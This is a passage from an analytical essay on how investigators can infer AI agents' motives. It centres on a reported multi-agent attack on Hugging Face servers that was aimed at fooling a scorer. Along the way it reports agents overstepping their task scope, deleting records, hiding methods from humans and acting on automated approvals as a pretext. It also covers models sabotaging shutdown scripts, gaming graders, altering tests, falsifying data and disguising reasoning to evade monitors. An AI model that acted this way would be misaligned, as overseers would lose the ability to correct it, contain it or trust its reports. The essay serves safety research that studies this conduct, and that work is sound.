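The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People often take this stance toward machines. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives the example "My phone thinks we're in the car park". He considers such phrases harmless because nobody takes them literally, but urges more caution with language models.

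Some philosophers go further and defend interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that language models have such states. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also examine whether models have the right kind of internal representations. An investigator doesn't have to settle any of this, provided the stance gives good predictions.

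A serious objection to inferring motives from one record is that a goal that explains a model's behaviour in one setting might predict little about its behaviour in another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that a language model's apparent beliefs can shift with the context, and that models readily play roles. The message board was full of talk about teams, owners and vetoes, so an agent that read it and then wrote about its duty to the "collective" may have been continuing in the same style. If so, "it wanted to help the group" describes a role the board prompted, and the same model might show no such wish when running alone.

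This is a good reason to doubt broad claims about what a model wants, but it matters less for claims about a single run. Even if PHASEONE[big] was playing a role, it organised the work on fooling the scorer for more than two days, and anyone trying to predict its next move would have been wise to treat fooling the scorer as its goal.

### How careful investigators can reach different conclusions

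The effect of starting assumptions is easiest to see with numbers, and all the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose the agents mainly wanted either to learn about the scorer or to get answers, and that "answers" means flags. (In reality, many wanted more than one thing.) Two investigators agree on how probable each piece of evidence would be under each motive:

| Evidence | If they mainly wanted to learn about the scorer | If they mainly wanted answers | Likelihood ratio |
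|---|---|---|---|
| They downloaded private datasets | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| They attacked although they already knew how to get the flags | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 |

The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. The downloads barely help, because agents would probably have taken the data in either case. The second piece of evidence is four times as probable if the agents wanted to learn about the scorer. If the two pieces are independent once the motive is given, the investigators can multiply the ratios:

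odds after = odds before × 0.94 × 4 ≈ odds before × 3.8.

Anna starts by giving each motive a probability of 50%. Her odds that the agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer rise from 1 to about 3.8, a probability of 79%. Ben has seen many AI systems look for answer keys, so he starts the scorer explanation at 10%. His odds rise from 1/9 to about 0.42, a probability of 30%. Both reasoned correctly from the same evidence and moved towards the scorer explanation, but only Anna now thinks it is probably right.

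Another independent piece of evidence with a ratio of 4 would raise Anna's estimate to 94% and Ben's to 63%. But more downloads would barely narrow the gap between their estimates. Downloads by hundreds of agents would not count as hundreds of independent pieces of evidence, because most of the attackers were copies of one model reading the same message board.

Part of Anna and Ben's disagreement might also be about what "answers" means. If the word includes working exploits, an agent that already has its flag might still attack Hugging Face to get an exploit. Suppose this raises the 0.20 in the table to 0.60. The ratio then falls from 4 to about 1.3, and Anna ends at 56% and Ben at 12%.

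The 0.80 in the table's most informative row is also open to challenge, because it depends on the assumption that the agents thought a flag alone would fail. If they had known that OpenAI's scorer would accept a flag alone, attacking Hugging Face to study the scorer would also have been surprising, and the evidence would favour that explanation much less.

### Whether a group can have a purpose that most members lack

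A company can set out to build a bridge even if most of its workers only want their wages. Similarly, the agents on the board may, as a group, have pursued a goal that few of them cared about individually.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a related problem about blame. Each fisherman in a group expects the others to overfish, so holding back alone would achieve little, and each deserves little blame when the stocks collapse. But if the group counts as a single agent, it is almost fully to blame because it could have saved the fish. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to share this blame among the members. Judging a group as one agent can therefore change the verdict, but none of the fishermen wanted the stocks to collapse. For a group to have a purpose, something must steer its members towards an outcome, as managers and contracts do in a company.

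One team on the board had built an easier replacement for a target program and stored it on the package server. Only one agent, B, was supposed to change the stored copy. When the copy disappeared, B seemed unresponsive. Another agent, D, worried about breaking the rule, but announced a countdown, received no objection and uploaded a backup. B later returned, thanked D and left the new copy alone. The team had restored the outcome while B was away, and B stopped once it was secure. Ward and colleagues look for roughly this pattern in a single agent.

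Coordination was often worse than this. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody replied. Another told the others to leave a shared code repository alone, then found that someone had changed it anyway. Goals on the board were vague, and several agents were interacting. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites an argument by Rajcic and Søgaard that methods for measuring goal-directedness falter under either condition.

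Most members seem to have shared the attack's main purpose, since 97 of the 100 agents that joined in the peak hour showed an interest in the scorer. PHASEONE[big]'s hope of reaching the ExploitGym targets through Hugging Face is a better candidate for a group purpose that most members lacked, since only 25 of the 100 mentioned resetting their targets. But this hope looks more like one coordinator's purpose than the group's, because the attack continued after PHASEONE[big] seemed to lose interest.

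Activity fell sharply once the group's coordinators stopped at the end of the attack. Many ordinary participants stopped at the same moment, so it isn't clear how much of the fall came from the group's dependence on its coordinators and how much from having fewer participants.

Showing that a group had a purpose would not establish each member's motive. An agent that mapped part of Hugging Face's network for PHASEONE[big] might have wanted easier targets too, or it might have wanted only to finish its assigned job.

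## Whether an agent's written reasoning shows its motive

An activity log looks the same whether an agent downloaded a dataset to find solutions or to learn about the scorer. Investigators may be able to tell the two apart from a transcript, because agents often wrote what they hoped to find before they looked. Investigators of human conduct can read a suspect's letters and ask questions afterwards, but they rarely have a text that the suspect produced while deciding what to do.

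Researchers ask whether such text is faithful and whether it is monitorable. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the model's action. It is monitorable if a person or another model can use it to detect something about the model's behaviour, such as cheating, more accurately than a simple baseline would. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence for one does not establish the other. Anyone inferring a motive from a transcript needs both, because the text has to contain the real reason and the reader has to recognise it.

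### Reasoning that does the work

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If a problem takes more steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of how the model reaches its answer, so the real steps are hard to leave out. Li and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues' distinction between reasoning that works as computation and reasoning that only rationalises an answer. Breaking into another company's servers over several days should take a lot of the first kind of reasoning.

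Agent 49903's reasoning is a good example. The agent abandoned its own experiment on the scorer minutes before submitting. It had judged the evidence for the calculated flag "strong enough (>90%)" and thought its experiment would help in less than 5% of cases. It first put the risk to its own task above 10%, then at "maybe >20%", and concluded "Don't". The estimates are crude, and the risk estimate changes within a few lines, but they lead to the decision the agent carried out.

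The agents also wrote things that counted against them. Many noted that the attack was outside their task. One agent that had just seen its flag too early decided to delete the record it could reach, although it expected the scorer to see the original. Courts give some weight to damaging admissions because people seldom invent them. This applies only partly to the agents, because an admission is risky only if the writer expects someone to use it, and the agents mostly wrote as though the scorer would ignore their reasoning. However, if they expected it to be ignored, they also had little reason to pretend.

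Such admissions are good evidence of what an agent believed, but weaker evidence of why it went ahead. If an agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, it almost certainly did not think the attack was permitted.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that shows this gap. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. It gave Astra simulated hacking tasks in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. In a subset of runs likely to produce out-of-scope behaviour, Astra considered the scope of its task every time and still often attacked targets on the internet. The wording of the instructions made far more difference. Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of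 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

In the same test, the reasoning sometimes revealed that Astra was acting on a pretext. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%) and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, its reasoning shows that it had recognised the messages as automated. Someone who saw only the actions might have concluded that Astra thought it had approval.

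A stated belief can also be an excuse. Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and was sometimes right. AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then acted out of scope. Those statements alone don't show whether the models were honestly mistaken or were using the idea as a convenient reason to continue.

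### Causes the text leaves out

The standard way to test faithfulness is to introduce something known to influence the model's answer, then check whether its written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) traces this method to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a bias in the prompt. In one version, the right answer to every worked example was (A). Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the answers the bias had steered them towards, and almost never mentioned the pattern.

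Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models trained to reason at length before answering mention what influenced their answers. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a separate experiment, models learned to exploit planted flaws in their scoring. They exploited the flaws on over 99% of prompts, but in most set-ups they mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

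The Hugging Face transcripts are very different from the planted-hint studies, because the agents in them discussed cheating at length. Difficulty probably explains much of the difference. A model can take a hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to mention the hint in its reasoning, whereas fooling an unseen scorer took days of planning. The planted-hint studies are therefore a poor guide to whether a long plan will appear in the reasoning, but a better guide to whether a small influence on a single decision will.

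Such influences could matter for the 100 agents whose reasons for joining the attack were tagged by analysis agents. When they joined, hundreds of others were joining too. An agent that joined because its peers did might still have written only about the scorer. The tags would then undercount imitation, even if someone checked them carefully.

More recent experiments give mixed results. *Lie to Me* describes an experiment in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models not trained to reason, but it used only one kind of hint, which tested whether a model tells users what they want to hear. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests 16 models by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changes. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary.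 The share was higher in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason.

The tasks in that study were judging whether a text was positive or negative and solving short maths problems. A sentence of reasoning may be unnecessary because another sentence repeats it, or because the model could have answered without reasoning. So the low figure shows that much of the reasoning was unnecessary, which doesn't mean it was false.

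No single measure of faithfulness would settle whether an agent's written reasoning shows its motive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do better on one measure may not improve its results on others.

### Tests of current models

The more practical tests for investigators measure whether a reader can catch a model doing something. In OpenAI's version, a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. The monitor may see only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything. Its score depends on the share of real cases it catches and the share of innocent cases it clears, so flagging every case doesn't help.

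Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. This is the best general evidence that transcripts help. A long run may still contain little reasoning about any particular decision. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote millions of tokens, but the published passages on why they joined are a line or two long.

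Astra's reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, largely because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote almost nothing. In a few tests, the gap remained even when Astra wrote at length. In one of these, which used health questions and a patient's opinion, the planted information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the planted information more often than Sol's did, so a model's private reasoning does not always reveal more than its final answer.

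Another of these tests used coding tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, much like the broken tasks in ExploitGym. Sol tended to describe its workarounds explicitly as bypassing a constraint. Astra often described the same sort of workaround as ordinary code modularisation, or tidying code into separate parts. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but an investigator who classified motives by wording could easily conclude that Sol was cheating and Astra was tidying up.

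OpenAI also measured how well models can control their reasoning when told to, for instance by avoiding certain words. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied with 60.9% of these instructions, Sol with 16.1%, and the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking with 1.7%. Asked to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly, so its written reasoning gave no evidence of how it reached the answer.

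OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a hard task inside unrelated text. That limits the danger mainly to tasks a model can do without written reasoning, but Astra can complete many more of these than earlier models could. Its control over its reasoning also grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI does not know why. The company is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it.

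OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring. They are therefore better evidence that Astra can disguise its reasoning than that it does so without instruction. However, OpenAI saw some cases in which Astra tried to evade a monitor simply because it knew one was there.

These results are somewhat reassuring about Sol's transcripts from July, since Sol had much less control over its reasoning than Astra did. They are less helpful for HPIM, which most of the attackers ran on, because OpenAI has not published the same measurements for it.

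### Messages to other agents

An agent that posted a message on the board usually wanted something from its readers. When KAM1196A was reluctant to sacrifice its run, another agent told it that there was "NO scoring value loss" and that the experiment "saves hundreds". In its own reasoning, KAM1196A was less certain. Its "gut" was against throwing away the remaining budget, though it accepted that its chances were already poor. The message shows what the sender wanted KAM1196A to do, but not whether the sender believed that hundreds would benefit. The sender's own reasoning might show that, but Wijk and colleagues do not quote it.

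Agents also posted things that were sincere but wrong. OUR057A announced that the agents' virtual computers were reset at regular intervals and told a team to prepare for the next reset. The prediction failed, and other agents quickly debunked it. Several agents accidentally set off their own alarms while experimenting on the scorer and misled the board. They then apologised, so at least some agents tried to correct false information they had spread.

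Nobody has published how often the messages in this case were false, and none of the twelve classifier sweeps specifically targeted deception between agents. Messages are still strong evidence of who had received which information or instructions, and when. For inferring motive, it is safer to treat a message as another action and ask what the sender wanted to achieve with it.

An agent could also withhold information from the board. One agent found a useful method and considered not sharing it yet, "to avoid swarm and service patch". If it had withheld it, the board would have contained no sign of the method or of the decision not to share it.

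### Explanations given afterwards

Investigators did not question HPIM about the attack. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

Even if investigators could question a copy of the agent, this would differ from interviewing a witness, because the copy would have no memory of the original agent's run. If they gave it the transcript, it would have the same text they have, and might be good at producing a plausible story about it. An agent whose run was still open would be a better subject, because it would have its own earlier work in its context. But it would be writing for a questioner, and might have reason to defend what it had done.

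Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated false claims to a human or failed to correct earlier falsifications. This shows that a model can keep up a deception under questioning, but OpenAI does not report how often it happened.

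An explanation given afterwards can still be a useful lead. If it cites a particular message as the reason for the action, investigators can check whether the model had read the message before it acted, and whether a rerun without the message turns out differently. The explanation itself deserves less weight than reasoning written before the action, because it was written to account for something the model had already done.

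### Passages with more than one reading

The agents' reasoning is compressed, and the agents shared a lot of context that a human reader lacks. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often seemed to understand messages that contained too little information to make sense on their own. They suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks. The investigators could not always follow the agents' meaning. For example, they did not know what "binding the forge" meant in an exchange about falsifying results.

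KAM1196A thought it could pass its task by intercepting a certain command. The investigators took this to be the command the agent would use to submit its own exploit, but say it may have meant commands from the scorer. Either way, the agent was trying to pass by deceiving the scorer, so the uncertainty is about its method, not its motive.

The remark about "swarm and service patch" is harder to interpret. The agent may have feared that other agents would alert humans, who would then fix the flaw it was using. It may also have worried that heavy use by the swarm would attract attention even if no one reported it. Wijk and colleagues think a software fix was unlikely to arrive in time to affect this agent, and suggest that "service patch" might mean human responses more generally. The passage is evidence that the agent was hiding from people if it was worried about being reported, but if it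 was worried about overuse, it may have been thinking mainly about keeping its method working.

The remark about a "less suspicious" way of loading code raises a similar problem. Wijk and colleagues list it among their strongest examples of agents trying to avoid detection by humans, and mention only in a footnote that an analysis agent thought it was aimed at a filter. Investigators would have to settle this from the lines before the remark. If a filter had just blocked the agent's previous attempt, and no person had been mentioned, the analysis agent was probably right. The published passage is too short to check this, and it is a paraphrase.

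Paraphrasing can change what an agent's reasoning appears to show. The verbatim passages in the METR and Redwood report mostly use "we" or leave out the subject, while many of the paraphrases use "I". Sometimes "we" clearly means a single agent, as in "board helps others but we don't need". In "peers doing it. We should continue", it could mean the agent or the whole group. Paraphrasing that "we" as "I" would hide the ambiguity, which matters in judging whether agents were acting for themselves or for the board. Li and colleagues also warn that summaries may drop hesitation and self-correction and make reasoning look more coherent than it was, though they did not test this.

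Readers sometimes misjudge written reasoning even when they have the full text. Li and colleagues asked models to analyse possible security flaws in code, then had a jury of three OpenAI models judge the analyses. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a correct reference answer. It gave the right verdict on 42% of one model's analyses, whereas answering "correct" every time would have scored 53%. Across three models' analyses, it labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

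Human readers did better, though not especially well. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two people judging the same analyses scored 0.56, while the jury scored about 0.15 with either of them. The experiment tested judgments of technical accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about reading motives. But the jury erred towards accepting plausible accounts, much as Sol did when it summarised the Hugging Face transcripts. Stricter instructions did not help, because the jury then accepted almost nothing as correct.

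A reader can also be right without help from the reasoning. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. The motive tags for the 100 attackers could be tested the same way, by having another reader assign them from the actions alone. If the tags matched, the reasoning would have added little. Wijk and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

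### What silence shows

Agents almost never wrote about alerting a human. Wijk and colleagues found three to six that considered it, which is under half a percent of the transcripts. Their search may have missed some. If it caught only one case in ten, the true number would be 30 to 60, or at most about 5% of the transcripts.

The few agents that considered reporting a problem outside their environment quickly dropped the idea. One thought about reporting exposed credentials and decided {That's not my task}, in the investigators' paraphrase. Another wrote "We can notify? No user. Avoid use secrets." A third concluded that it could not report the problem outside its environment. None of them looked for a way to do so, although agents had internet access and one had found that it could send email. Some agents posted about problems on the message board instead, including one that called for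 urgent containment after seeing a private key.

How much the silence of the rest proves depends on how likely an agent was to write the thought down. Let *d* be the chance that an agent which considered alerting someone would write this, and that the sweep would find it. Ignoring false hits, the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is

(1 − *d*) / 1.

Finding nothing lowers the odds that the agent considered it by 80% if *d* is 0.8, but by only 10% if *d* is 0.1.

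*d* may have been fairly high, because the agents wrote freely about scope, ethics and cheating, and contacting a human would have taken some planning. But a thought can influence a model without appearing in the text. Digital Applied (2026) summarises Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. In coding environments where the risk of gaming the grader was high, about 24% of training episodes showed signs that the model was aware of being graded. The model almost never wrote this down, and researchers detected the awareness with tools that examine its internal computation.

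So if an agent's written reasoning doesn't mention telling anyone about the attack, that is weak evidence that the agent never had a simple thought, such as that someone should know about it. It is much stronger evidence that the agent never worked out a plan to tell anyone.

The rarity of written reasoning about deceiving people likewise doesn't rule out that motive. OpenAI's researchers told Wijk and colleagues that a separate search for severe deception, which was still under way, had found nothing notable either. An elaborate scheme to fool human reviewers would probably have left more of a trace, but giving a malicious file an innocent label takes almost no planning, so an agent could have done that to mislead a person without writing about it.

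## Testing a proposed motive by running the situation again

A transcript shows what one agent wrote and did on one occasion. If the agent's written reasoning gives several reasons for an attack, or leaves one out, reading it more closely may not show which reason led the agent to attack. Investigators can sometimes find out by running the model again with one feature of the situation changed.

Before a rerun, investigators have to state what effect each explanation predicts the change will have, because someone who has already seen the results can usually adjust a favoured motive to fit them. They then run the model many times with the change and many times without it, and compare how often the behaviour they want to explain occurs. They need many runs because a model's choices are partly random.

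The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6 Astra, described above, was a simple case. More explicit instructions about internet access reduced attacks outside its task from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. With rates p₁ and p₂ and n₁ and n₂ runs, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

which is about 1.5 percentage points here. The rates differ by 11.6 points, far more than chance would explain. If a behaviour never appears in *n* runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. So 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a rate of 0.3%, which would still produce many incidents in a model that people run millions of times.

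### The shutdown dispute of 2025

The best known dispute of this kind began when Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether models would let themselves be switched off. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave each model some simple maths problems and told it partway through that its computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. When Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged it in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.

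One possible explanation was that the models wanted to survive. Palisade had told them both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing, and critics suggested that the models may instead have put the first instruction ahead of the second.

If the critics were right, clearer instructions should have ended the resistance, but they only reduced it. Palisade tried four clearer wordings, the strongest of which told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority over any other instruction. OpenAI's models still often disabled the shutdown script. One of them, codex-mini, prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests despite instructions to allow it even if the task was unfinished.

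Palisade also warned the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, which should matter to a model that wants to survive. Resistance rose substantially in all of them. This fits a wish to survive, but Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the warning as fiction, and a model playing a character who fears death would behave the same way.

Models often reported that they had ignored the shutdown instruction because it came from the user and the developer's instructions ranked higher. Palisade also tested this explanation, by moving the shutdown instruction into the developer's part of the prompt. If the explanation had been right, resistance should have fallen, but it rose. Schlatter and colleagues concluded that the explanation was probably a rationalisation, a conclusion they could not have reached by reading the original runs alone.

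In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda describe their own version of the test, built mainly for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to keep asking for the next problem and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the machine down. The researchers ran each variant 1,000 times.

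| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| The same, and allowing the shutdown outranks every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and the shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

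Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. Google DeepMind counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, even if Gemini only tried to submit early or save its work. The 7% in the first row therefore doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two teams' rates aren't comparable.

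The model complied once it knew which instruction took priority, as expected if it had merely been unsure. A strong wish to survive should have made it resist more when it learned that it would be wiped. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour in this environment.

Their design has two weaknesses. First, the third version changed two things at once. Gemini had sometimes stopped requesting problems because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown, so the researchers also told it to keep going. That added instruction may explain some of the rise from 84% to 100%. Second, the threat of being wiped appeared only alongside instructions that already produced perfect compliance, so a weak wish to survive might not have shown up. Adding the threat to the 84% version would have been a more sensitive test. Palisade did something close to this with its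 "never run again" warning, and resistance rose.

Google DeepMind accepts that both sets of results are consistent with a mild preference for survival, but considers this environment too noisy to measure one. When it tried Palisade's clearer wordings in its own environment, they worked less well than the wordings it had written itself. A few sentences in the prompt could therefore determine whether resistance seemed to persist or disappear.

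A commenter on Palisade's post tested a more specific idea, that the models were acting as if an automated grader from their training would score them at the end. The commenter rewrote the instructions in terms of points, so that after a shutdown notice the model could earn points only by letting the shutdown happen. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided the shutdown, and codex-mini avoided it once. When the commenter added a line very similar to Palisade's warning, no model avoided the shutdown more than twice. The result for o3 is the most convincing, because the commenter had adjusted the wording using only the other two models.

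Another objection, in the comments on Google DeepMind's post, was that "ambiguity" is the wrong diagnosis. A model may work out that staying switched on helps with almost any task, and allow shutdown only because it cares even more about explicit instructions. Developers would then have to forbid each unwanted shortcut separately. One of the post's authors replied that reasoning about the task at hand was enough to explain everything they had seen, so the experiment was no longer evidence of a general drive. Both views predict the same rates in every version in the table, so these reruns could not show which was right.

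The exchange settled that this experiment is poor evidence for a survival drive. Palisade had offered that explanation only as a hypothesis, and researchers on both sides came to agree that the main cause was a push to complete the task. They did not establish why some models kept resisting shutdown when their instructions seemed clear, or whether the push to complete tasks would lead more capable models to resist it more generally.

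By 2026 researchers were also studying whether models protect one another. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more when they knew other models existed. The researchers suggested that models might be imitating human loyalty or have a general aversion to harming other agents. The increase doesn't favour either explanation, because a model has to know about another model to protect it, whatever its motive.

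### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The commenter's idea about graders is hard to test because a grader usually rewards what the user wants. A model trying to please the grader then behaves exactly like one trying to help the user. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two motives by teaching models that the grader and other people wanted different things.

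The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote thousands of fictional memos, news articles and other documents with the help of a language model. In one set, the grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and gave both copies the same tasks. If *f* is a style, *G* the grader and *D* the other party, they measured

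R(G wants f, D wants the opposite) − R(G wants the opposite, D wants f),

where R is how often the model uses style *f*. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. (For most of their comparisons they used the difference in log-odds, which works better for rates near 0% or 100%.)

The researchers could have put these claims in the prompt, but many were silly, such as the claim that OpenAI's leadership insisted on a particular kind of quotation mark. A model might not have believed them, and it might also have noticed the test. When the researchers did state such a conflict openly, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred.

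The researchers needed two parties with opposing preferences because a model that learns what one party prefers may assume that another party agrees. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned only that EU law favoured a coding style. It concluded that the leadership must favour the style too, and adopted it. Without an opposing preference, the researchers would have mistaken this for deference to EU law. They also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but did less well with a model trained to please users.

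They then applied it to o3 at four points in a training run that did not include safety training. On coding style, o3 sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. Its choices between users, leadership and EU law changed much less.

A test of honesty gave a more worrying result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

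| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. But 87% was close to how often it broke the promise before it had seen any documents, so it had not learned to lie from them. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern.

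Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to pass by altering the tests. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to cheat. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so Højmark and colleagues think the models had picked up a broader tendency to satisfy the grader.

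This makes OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack more plausible, because it shows that rewarding a model for cheating can make it care more about whatever grades it. It doesn't show that this happened to HPIM, the internal model behind most of the attack. The tests mostly used short coding tasks, and the o3 results come from one training run. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval as a means, for example to avoid being retrained. A failure to find an effect would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise their documents and training many times before they got reliable results.

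### Removing possible reasons

Investigators of a real incident usually have more than two possible reasons to consider. Aditya and Gerson investigated such a case with Kimi K2.5 in *Why did my model do that?*, a 2026 project advised by Rajamanoharan and Nanda. They asked the model to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. While reading the company's files, the model found that the main client was using the product to watch and target an ethnic minority. It added a warning to the email in 65% of runs.

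The model's written reasoning mentioned ethics, the law and the interests of investors, among other things. Aditya and Gerson first replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, and the warnings stopped. Removing only the ethical content reduced the warning rate to 35%. Changes aimed at legal risk or at protecting investors each lowered the rate by about 10 points. The rate fell close to zero, to about 3%, only when they removed several reasons together.

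Some reasons had no visible effect until stronger ones were gone. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once the researchers had removed several other reasons. An investigator who tests reasons one at a time could therefore miss one that matters.

Changing the recipient affected how often Kimi added warnings. It did so in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. If it had mainly wanted to expose the abuse, it should have warned the reporter and the regulator more often. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the recipient's financial stake in the company also mattered, which the reasoning alone would not have suggested.

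They acknowledge that the main weakness of such experiments is the difficulty of knowing exactly what a change has altered. Replacing Myanmar with Sweden changes the country, but it may also make the story less believable. *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, which draws on more than 20 test environments, warns that conflicting instructions and unintended hints often produce behaviour that looks interesting but reveals little about motive. The shutdown test had such conflicting instructions. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* mentions a related criticism, that researchers often search deliberately for alarming behaviour, which leaves it unclear how common that behaviour is in ordinary use.

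*Model Incrimination*, a paper on six such environments, recommends reading the written reasoning for possible explanations, then changing the environment to test them. There is no known true answer to check against, so the paper relies on agreement between independent experiments. These showed fairly clearly that Kimi K2 Thinking took shortcuts because it tended to prefer less effort. It remained uncertain whether the model believed it was going against the user's wishes.

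*Why did my model do that?* describes a further test of K2 Thinking that suggests why that belief is hard to establish. The model had read a file containing a secret number. It called this legitimate 80% of the time when asked in a continuation of the same run, but never when asked to judge the run as an outsider. One commenter took this as a sign that there may be no fixed motive to find, because the model reasons differently in each context. But a rerun can still show what made the model more or less likely to read the file, however it judges the act afterwards.

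### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for a motive in a model's internal activations. They often use a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from the activations whether an idea such as "this answer will be graded" is present.

Højmark and colleagues summarise Anthropic's findings from such methods. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. Claude Fable 5's internal patterns differed between tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on, and the difference grew during training.

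Anthropic went further with Fable 5 by steering it, which means adding to or subtracting from particular activations while the model runs. When the researchers suppressed the activation pattern associated with a grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This kind of rerun changes the model's internal state, and it gives much better evidence that thoughts about the grader were affecting its behaviour.

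Steering has the same weakness as changing the prompt, because the pattern may represent more than one idea. Suppressing "a grader will check this" might also suppress "this should be correct", and the model would earn less reward whichever idea had motivated it. Steering also requires access to the model's internals. Saved transcripts don't contain activations, so investigators of the Hugging Face attack would have needed a working copy of the model for this test too.

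### Reruns that would separate the readings of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's test with Codex's software and instructions, described above, was such a rerun. It shows that the setting mattered a great deal, but Codex differs from the research set-up in too many ways for the test to reveal the agents' motives.

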